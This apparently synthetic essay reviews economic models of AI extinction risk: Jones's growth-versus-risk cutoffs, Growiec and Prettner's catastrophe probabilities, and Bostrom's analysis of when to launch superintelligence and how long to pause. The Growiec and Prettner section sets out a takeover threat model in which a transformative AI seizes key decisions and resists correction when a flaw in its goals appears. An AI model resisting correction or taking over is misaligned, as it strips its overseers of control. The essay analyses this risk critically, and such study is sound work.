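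Forecasts of very fast growth can also make the risk easy to overlook, because they usually describe what happens if nothing goes badly wrong. Moll and Imas explicitly list the absence of destructive cyberattacks among their conditions for double-digit growth. A prediction of 30% growth throughout the 2030s likewise assumes that no catastrophe destroys the economy.

The benefits and dangers of AI don't always rise together. Better safety research could make a given system less risky, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold are less risky to begin with. Anyone who assumes a lower risk for these reasons should also base their estimate of the benefits on the growth and medical progress that such tools could realistically bring.

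### A range for each input

Survey estimates of extinction risk usually average over futures with and without powerful AI. If a researcher thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving and that weaker AI is harmless, an overall estimate of 5% implies a 10% risk if powerful AI arrives. Under the same assumptions, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 0.8%.

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. A calculation should take all its inputs from the same column. Double-digit growth belongs at the high end of the second column's growth range, where the higher risks are also most plausible.

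| Input | AI mainly assists people | AI can do most human work |
|---|---|---|
| US growth over the next 15 years | 2–3% a year | 3.5–5% a year, with a small chance of 10–30% |
| Medical progress | Up to about 1.7 times as many successful drugs, with little effect on death rates before the mid-2030s | From a modest speed-up to 50–100 years of progress in a decade, after a delay for trials |
| Probability of existential catastrophe | Well below 1% | About 1% to more than 10% |

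## Models that trade growth against extinction

Economists judge whether AI is worth the risk by comparing the total wellbeing that people could expect with it and without it, given forecasts of growth and medical progress and a probability of catastrophe. They don't just count lives, because people want money for much more than staying alive. From this comparison they calculate a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still the better choice.

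The best-known calculation is in Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). An earlier working paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), used simpler equations. Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximize total wellbeing and counts being dead as zero. The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though Jones accepts that many people would disagree.

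### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones models an AI that makes the economy grow at rate *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. People choose in advance how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. People survive with probability e^(−*δT*). If they do, each person consumes *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) every year from then on, where *c*₀ is consumption today.

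Let *u*(*c*) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, and let *u*′(*c*) be the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The planner then wants to make this as large as possible:

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by *gc*, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to utility. It also brings a probability *δ* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. The right time to stop is when the gain and the expected loss are equal:

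*g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) = *δ* × *u*(*c*)

Dividing both sides by *δ* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives Jones's rule:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Switching the AI on is therefore worthwhile only if *g*/*δ* is above 6. If it is, people should keep the AI running until they are so rich that a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption.

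If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10 and people should use it for a while. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5 and they should never switch it on. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the rule, and he cautions in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. But they show that a small change in risk can reverse the decision. With 10% growth, people should never switch the AI on if the annual risk is above about 1.7%. With 4.5% growth, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline, that threshold would be 0.75%.

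How long people should use the AI depends mostly on utility curvature (*γ*), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% annual risk.

| Utility curvature (*γ*) | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
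| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With *γ* = 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for making people 55 times richer if humanity survives. A 55-fold difference is roughly the gap between the United States and the world's least developed countries. By comparison, output per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

At today's population, a one-in-three chance of extinction means about 2.7 billion expected deaths. AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life in this model, so the planner is giving up lives for wealth.

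The model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI, which favours using it. In a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses and 2% annual growth after people switch the AI off. Adding that growth cut the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, and made the AI not worth using at all in another.

### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

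Jones uses a standard formula for utility:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* = 1

The formula includes the constant *ū* because death counts as zero and, when *γ* is above 1, the second part of the formula is negative. Without a positive constant, people in the model would be better off dead. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

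For example, if *γ* = 2 and average US consumption today is set to 1, then *ū* is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/*c*. An average American has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption raises their utility to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. The first doubling therefore provides half of all the utility that more wealth could add. An extra year of life, by contrast, is worth at least 6 to anyone at least as rich as the average American today.

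As people get richer, they have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from further growth. With *γ* = 2, the value of a year of life relative to consumption, *v*(*c*), is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. With *γ* = 1, it is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only after a 55-fold rise. Utility is logarithmic when *γ* = 1 and has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing. Poorer people also have a lower *v*(*c*), so they would accept more risk.

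This way of valuing life comes from *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007). The share of US resources spent on health care rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and Hall and Jones concluded that the increase was a sensible use of money. They reasoned that a third car or another television adds little to a year that is already comfortable, while an extra year lets people enjoy everything they have. They projected that the best share would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century, but said spending should stop rising if medicine could no longer extend life, for instance if nobody could live beyond 100.

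In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones applied the same reasoning to dangerous inventions. A 2013 draft contains what he calls a Russian roulette model. Each generation can do research, which usually raises consumption by a proportion *ḡ* but has a small probability *π* of killing them. Research is worthwhile only if *ḡ* exceeds *v*(*c*) × *π*/(1 − *π*), which is almost the same rule as for AI. If *γ* is 1 or more, a society that keeps getting richer eventually reaches a point where it should stop doing research.

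The draft also considers a society that can move scientists from consumer goods to life-saving inventions. It never has to stop growing, though it may choose to let consumption grow by 1% a year when 4% was possible. The planner in *The AI Dilemma* can't move scientists this way and must either accept the AI with all its risks or do without it.

Most evidence puts *γ* above 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) treat 1.5 as realistic, based on studies of people's ordinary financial choices. They warn that nobody knows whether the same value applies to extinction risk. The studies give a reason to doubt the one-in-three gamble, but they don't show that the right cutoff is 2% or 4%.

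### Adding longer lives

In Jones's richer model, wealth grows over time and AI can reduce the mortality hazard. AI now poses a one-time risk at the start instead of an annual one. If the planner adopts the AI, everyone dies immediately with probability *δ*. If they survive, consumption grows faster forever, and people may also live longer.

Total welfare depends on growth *g* and the mortality hazard *m*:

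*U*(*g*, *m*) = *N*₀ × [ *ū*/(*ρ* − *b* + *m*) + (*c*₀^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*)) × 1/(*ρ* − *b* + *m* + (*γ* − 1)*g*) ]

*N*₀ is today's population, *ρ* is the discount rate and *b* is the birth rate. The first part of the formula is the welfare people would have if they were always infinitely rich. The second part is negative when *γ* is above 1, and measures how far they fall short of that welfare. Growth can only shrink this shortfall, while a lower death rate increases the first part, which is much larger.

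The combination *ρ* − *b* + *m* acts as an overall discount rate. Impatience and deaths reduce the weight of later years, and births increase it because more people are alive to enjoy them. Jones sets *ρ* − *b* at 1%, and without AI he assumes 2% growth and a 1% annual risk of death. With *γ* = 2 and *c*₀ = 1, welfare per person alive today is then

7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

If AI raises growth to 10% and doesn't change mortality, the shortfall drops from 25 to about 8.3 and welfare rises to 341.7. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *δ*) × 341.7 = 325, which gives a cutoff for *δ* of 4.9%. If the death rate also halves to 0.5%, welfare rises to about 458 and the cutoff rises to 29.0%.

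Jones reports these cutoffs for different values of *γ*:

| Utility curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* = 2, instant infinite wealth raises the cutoff from 4.9% to only 7.1%. This is partly because utility has a ceiling, and partly because people would have grown much richer without AI, so faster growth mostly brings the same comforts sooner.

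The disagreement over growth forecasts therefore matters less than it seems. Putting other growth rates into Jones's formula, with *γ* = 2 and no change in mortality, gives a cutoff of about 0.8% for growth of 2.5% a year and 2.9% for growth of 4.5%. No growth rate, however high, raises the cutoff above 7.1%. With *γ* = 1.5, the cutoff for 10% growth would be about 10%, so the choice of *γ* matters more than whether growth is moderate or explosive.

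The same formula can separate the value of wealth from the value of longer life. Jones reports only the first and last rows of the next table. The other rows are new calculations using his equation with *γ* = 2.

| What AI changes | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 4.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate 5% lower | 7.3% |
| 10% growth, death rate 10% lower | 9.7% |
| No extra growth, death rate halved | 25.8% |
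| 10% growth, death rate halved | 29.0% |

Nearly all of the 29% comes from the fall in deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the overall discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of future utility worth a third more. A planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for that gain, because a 75% chance of four-thirds of the original value is equal to the original value. The cutoffs with halved mortality therefore all stay above 25%, however high *γ* is.

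Jones assumes that an AI able to produce 10% growth would also reduce deaths by finding cures for diseases such as cancer and heart disease. The death rate in his model does not depend on income, so the model's large cutoffs don't support the claim that AI will save lives by making people richer.

The deaths prevented by higher incomes would justify a much lower cutoff. If the income needed to prevent one death starts at Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint and rises in proportion to income, tripling US incomes would prevent about 11% of deaths, which gives a cutoff of around 10%. Even that is too high, because Jones's formula assumes the death rate falls on the first day, while incomes take eleven years to triple at 10% growth. If income affects survival in rich countries as little as the Swedish lottery study suggests, the cutoff would stay close to 4.9%.

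### How much is half the death rate?

Halving the death rate adds far more years of life in Jones's model than it would in reality. Jones gives everyone the same risk of death at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real adults face a risk that roughly doubles every eight years. If medicine halved that risk at every age, a 68-year-old would have the same risk of death as a 60-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer.

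An eight-year gain in life expectancy would still justify a substantial risk of extinction. The cutoff would be about 13.5% for someone who has 40 years left and discounts at 1% a year, ignoring any change in income. At the recent pace of progress against heart disease and strokes, that gain would take at least a century, and a cutoff of 29% would require a far larger gain.

Jones also assumes that without AI the death rate would never fall. If ordinary medicine would have halved it 50 years later than AI, the cutoff drops from 29.0% to about 20%. If slow clinical trials delayed the halving until 15 years after the AI, and it would never have happened otherwise, the cutoff would be about 24%. The effect of this delay is small only if the welfare of future people counts, since many people alive today would die during the wait.

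### When the future counts for more

In the working paper, a lower discount rate, which gives distant generations more weight, makes the planner more cautious as long as AI only makes people richer. With *γ* = 2, lowering *ρ* − *b* from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cutoff for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as the overall discount rate does, because extinction would end an almost endless future in which most people would be rich even without AI.

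If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses and the cutoff rises above 90%. The overall discount rate falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it, which raises the value of a steady stream of utility from about 182 years' worth to 2,000. Because the future with AI counts for eleven times as much, the planner would accept up to a ten-in-eleven chance of extinction to get it.

This result depends on the birth rate staying fixed while the death rate falls, which makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After 500 years there would be about 12 times as many people as otherwise. The planner accepts the risk mostly for the sake of these additional people, rather than to lengthen the lives of people alive when the AI arrives.

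If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, *ρ* − *b* + *m* wouldn't change. The low-discount cutoff would fall back from over 90% to 3.1%, and the original 29.0% would fall back to 4.9%.

Jones anticipated the concern and offered a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that. But this example holds births fixed too. If half as many people were born each year and each lived twice as long, total wellbeing would be unchanged and the planner would accept no risk. Most people would still think a longer life benefits the person who lives it, and a population total can hide that benefit.

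The 29% cutoff is easier to defend than the one above 90%. The formula stays the same if the birth rate is zero and *ρ* is 1%, but it then describes people who care only about their own remaining lives. They would accept a 29% risk if their life expectancy doubled to 200 years. Without births, a cutoff above 90% would require a negative discount rate, meaning that people cared more about a year in the distant future than about this one.

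The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* objects that an AI able to double lifespans could also change the birth rate. It lets population growth vary and finds that a planner would accept a 52% risk of extinction to raise that growth from 1% to 2% a year. Giving each additional person less weight reduces the acceptable risk to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the weight declines. How the planner values additional people therefore matters about as much as any forecast about AI.

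Jones reworked this part of the model before publishing it. He notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* that the April 2024 version adds up each person's lifetime utility and gives society a separate discount rate from the one people apply to their own lives, so lowering the weight on future generations no longer changes how much an individual values living to 200. In a 2025 summary of the published results, Jones gives a cutoff of about 25% for halving mortality with *γ* = 3, even if society doesn't discount at all. For growth alone, he gives 2% or less with *γ* = 2 or 3. The cutoffs above 90% are therefore best treated as a product of the earlier equations.

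### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner, who leave longer lives out of their main calculations, reach far lower cutoffs than Jones. They consider transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people can. They think growth would explode only if such an AI took over the most important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise limit growth.

They divide the route to catastrophe into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁, and takes over with probability *p*₂. Its goals then conflict with human survival from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, there is a probability *p*₄ that the AI resists correction when a flaw in its goals appears later. The total probability of catastrophe is

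*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each step has a probability of 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner admit that the individual probabilities are rough guesses.

Some of their catastrophes happen at once, as when an AI diverts all energy to a goal unrelated to people. Others take time. An AI might neglect a human need such as fresh water, let the side effects of rapid growth build up, or stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it. Timing matters to the planner because people could enjoy decades of extraordinary wealth before a delayed catastrophe.

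For their main results, Growiec and Prettner assume a 3% discount rate, 30% growth after a takeover and *γ* = 1.5. The planner then accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%, and accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years later. These thresholds are practically equivalent, because at that discount rate everything after year 196 has only 0.28% of the total weight. If the risk keeps rising as people consume more, the planner never builds the AI.

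Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk, because they care more about the wealth that follows. Their numbers support this only when utility has no upper limit. With *γ* = 1, where it has none, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the cutoff from 45% to 88%. With *γ* = 1.5, where utility is limited, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%.

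They also calculate what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop the AI. With *γ* = 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, consumption would return to its starting level after about seven years, so this is less extreme than it sounds. Those years would still be very hard, because people would begin with an eighth of what they would otherwise have.

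The cutoff falls sharply as *γ* rises above 1, from 45% at *γ* = 1 to 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. The ceiling on utility explains only part of this drop. Jones chooses a utility function that matches what people pay for safety, whereas Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than one dollar a year.

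With *γ* = 1.5, people today are so far above subsistence that they already have 99.5% of the utility that infinite wealth could provide, so no amount of growth could justify an extinction risk above 0.5%. This implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for that American. Jones uses $250,000, which he takes from the VSL.

The last column of the table below repeats the calculation using Jones's value of life and Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions. The last two columns are new calculations, not results from either paper.

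| Utility curvature (*γ*) | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

The cutoff still falls steeply as *γ* rises, but it no longer collapses. Defending 0.28% on these assumptions requires arguing either that people undervalue their own lives about seventyfold when they accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, or that extinction is much worse than the sum of individual deaths. The second argument is far more plausible, but Growiec and Prettner's calculation doesn't reflect it, because the only loss it counts from extinction is the wellbeing that people would have had.

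## Models that count only people alive today

In Jones's models, part of the loss from extinction is the welfare of people who would have been born later. Bostrom leaves those people out in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he had already concluded in his 2014 book that this view favours speed, because people may die before advanced technology can save them.

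Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months. The operation could kill them at once, but if it works they gain many years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

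The comparison to heart surgery correctly accounts for the deaths that will occur without superintelligence, but it exaggerates how bad that alternative is. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about four decades. Surgeons also know from past operations how often patients die, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

### Where the 97% comes from

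Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching lengthens the average life if

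(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. If life became both 20 years longer and twice as good, the cutoff would rise from 33% to 67%.

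The 97% cutoff depends on counting a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life now. With a constant hazard *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, a person's remaining life has a present value of 1/(*m* + *ρ*) years. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 40 years of remaining life are worth 18.2 years and an expected 1,400 are worth 32.6. The cutoff therefore falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. Living forever would raise it only to about 45%.

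The table applies the same method to smaller gains. Bostrom reports the first two figures in the middle column, and the rest are new calculations from his formula.

| Average years left after success | Cutoff with no discounting | Cutoff at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 48 | 17% | 8% |
| 42 | 5% | 2% |

Even the 44% cutoff is probably too high, because Bostrom, like Jones, assumes everyone has the same risk of death at every age. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, they would risk losing more of the early years, which discounting barely reduces, and the cutoff would be about 28%.

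Only medical advances could produce the gain in the first row. The last row, a gain of two years, is a better guide to the effect of higher incomes. Even that is more than any of the earlier estimates for a doubling of income, except those that attribute the whole gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries to money. Much of the gain would go to children not yet born, whom a person-affecting calculation may leave out. So if AI only made people richer, people alive today who considered only the length of their own lives should refuse a risk of extinction above about 5%.

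Greater wealth could also make life better. If every year of life became 10% better and people lived two years longer, the undiscounted cutoff would rise from 5% to 13%. But wealth alone could hardly make life two or ten times as good, which are the larger improvements Bostrom considers. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of an average American's life only one-sixth better. A doubling would have to come from something else, such as better health or new kinds of experience, or from gains for people who are very poor today.

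### How long to wait

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most realistic option, launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, these ordinary deaths from age and disease are the main drawback of waiting. An earlier paper, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighed the danger of deploying superintelligence against other threats to humanity that it could help to prevent, such as bioweapons.

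His model starts with a probability of catastrophe *p*₀, which safety research reduces by a fixed percentage each year. If that percentage is 10%, the continuous rate *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The average number of years people can expect to live if the launch comes after *t* years is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow success.

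If *p* is the probability of catastrophe at a given moment, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

The left side is how much another year of safety research lowers the risk. The right side is the share of people who would die during that year but would have survived a launch, minus a small amount for the year that everyone else lives through.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The left side is 0.105 × 20%, or 2.1 percentage points. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so the right side is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or 1.9 points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and remains so for eight months, until the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

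As safety research gets faster, the best delay first rises and then falls. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years. At 90% a year, they should wait only 1.7 years, because by then researchers have removed nearly all the risk.

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how each changes the best delay when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

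| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

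Discounting lengthens the delay, especially when safety research is slow. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If safety never improves, the best choice is never to launch.

If life would be better after the launch, the best delay is shorter, because each year of waiting is spent in the worse life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favors launching sooner, because people are impatient for the better life to begin. But no improvement is large enough to justify an immediate launch at every level of risk, because a better life also makes it more valuable to raise the chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and safety that improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that an immediate launch is never best when the risk is above about 34%.

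The last row reflects that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He uses a curvature of 0.26, from studies in health economics. (This curvature applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's *γ*, which applies to consumption.) At that curvature, a person would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Many people would refuse that too, and estimates based on ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how people value a life of centuries.

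### Too many deaths while waiting

Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. This gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. It implies more than 200 million deaths in the first year of a delay, when the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. The error makes little difference to a choice between developing AI now and never developing it, if future years aren't discounted, but it matters a great deal for a delay of a few years.

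If *m*₀ is 0.75% instead, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen from 20% to 6%, which takes about 11 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom gives eight months for the same case. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the best delay somewhat. If that rate has reached 1% by launch, the best delay is nearly nine years.

The correction is smaller under the assumptions in the table's third row, but it still lengthens the best delay. With the lower death rate, the best delay rises from zero to 2.4 years for a 20% initial risk, and from 6.7 years to about 11 for a 50% initial risk.

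Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. With a realistic death rate, a delay of around a decade can be best even at a moderate initial risk. These new calculations still assume that researchers can keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year, and nobody knows whether they can.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they have deployed it widely. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.) Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use its abilities to speed up their own work. They would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would then slow again.

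In most of his examples, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then by 25% a year for one year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk almost in half. At the 5% rate, the next five years would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until it arrives. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk is 20% at the start of those five years, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

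Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, he finds that they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The phrase makes the plan sound safer than it is, because with an initial risk of 50%, there is still a 26% chance at launch that AGI will kill everyone.

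The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom chose its size to illustrate the idea. He gives reasons to expect such a burst but no measurements of one. If researchers learned little from the finished system, people who had rushed to build it would have given up years of earlier safety work for nothing. The plan also requires developers to keep a dangerous but valuable system off the market for more than a year. The case for pausing late rather than early is stronger, because it only requires a month of research on the finished system to be more useful than a month on its predecessors.

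Safety tests can improve on a fixed pause. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and its chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing extends the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly increases the risk. Tests like these can reveal that a system is very dangerous, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if developers act on the results.

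### How a pause could go wrong

In Bostrom's models, people can freely choose the launch date. But he warns that a real pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it mattered. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could shift research from companies to the military, with less openness and more interest in weapons.

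Progress in chips and algorithms might also continue during a pause. Developers could then make a sudden leap when it ended, before society had got used to weaker systems. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause might become permanent even if nobody intended it. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they have personal reasons to extend the pause. By the time the new end date arrives, others with the same reasons may have replaced them.

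With exponential discounting and a constant death rate, someone who plans a three-year delay and repeats the calculation after one year finds that two years remain, because the AI has become safer in the meantime. An endless delay would instead come from politics, or from people who discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses its head start for extra safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart, and the best pause in his model is often 1.3 years, so the safest kind of pause may be too short.

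A government moratorium could last longer, but it would bring more bureaucracy and perhaps more military involvement. An international ban with effective inspections could avoid some of these problems, but it would be the hardest to lift, and its enforcement could become oppressive. Bostrom suggests a more limited option in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

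His list is a useful warning about bad policy, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are. He also pays less attention to how a race to AGI could go wrong, such as developers skipping the late pause that his advice depends on.

### What people would accept

People should not necessarily accept a risk just because it leaves life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his formula can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Critics on the forum where he posted the paper called the certain killing horrific and argued that the gamble is worse, since the 3% who survived the killing could have children and rebuild.

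He replied that 97% is only the level of risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and that calling it acceptable would be misleading. His later models include some of what the simple one omits. He also sees a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is a fair reply about the 97%. But the later models still add up years of life for people alive today and give no value to humanity's survival, so the critics' comparison applies to them at lower levels of risk.

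The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think it mad to ask. He himself cares about future generations, whom the calculation leaves out.

Bostrom discusses people's concern for others. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and young adults may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people already alive. Concern for children who might live in the 22nd century also favors waiting, with no similar concern for elderly relatives to offset it.

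It is hard to tell how much people care about those children. One commenter on the forum argued that low birth rates and weak action on climate change suggest they care little. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence that not everyone shares Häggström's priorities. But people can care more about their own families than about future generations and still object strongly to there being no future generations.

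Even modest concern of this kind makes the best launch date much later. Another commenter put Bostrom's formulas into code and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from nearly 19% to about 6%.

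Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving readers a reason to accelerate AI while leaving himself able to answer objections by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. On the forum, Bostrom said that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct, all things considered. He thinks it might form part of a better view, and that philosophers should be free to study one part at a time. He had planned to analyse the interests of future people as well, but left this for later work that he might never do.

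It is reasonable to study one moral view at a time, and the paper states that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is so only if future people don't count. A policymaker who read only the conclusion could easily miss the condition. (Häggström's further complaint, that Bostrom ignores consent, is a separate matter, as is Bostrom's argument that priority for the worst-off favours speed.)

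### When the treatments arrive, and who gets them

In Bostrom's main models, death rates fall on the day of the launch. He accepts that AI systems just short of AGI would probably not reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments take time to test and distribute. He assumes that superintelligence would overcome these delays, but trials of anti-ageing drugs might still take many years.

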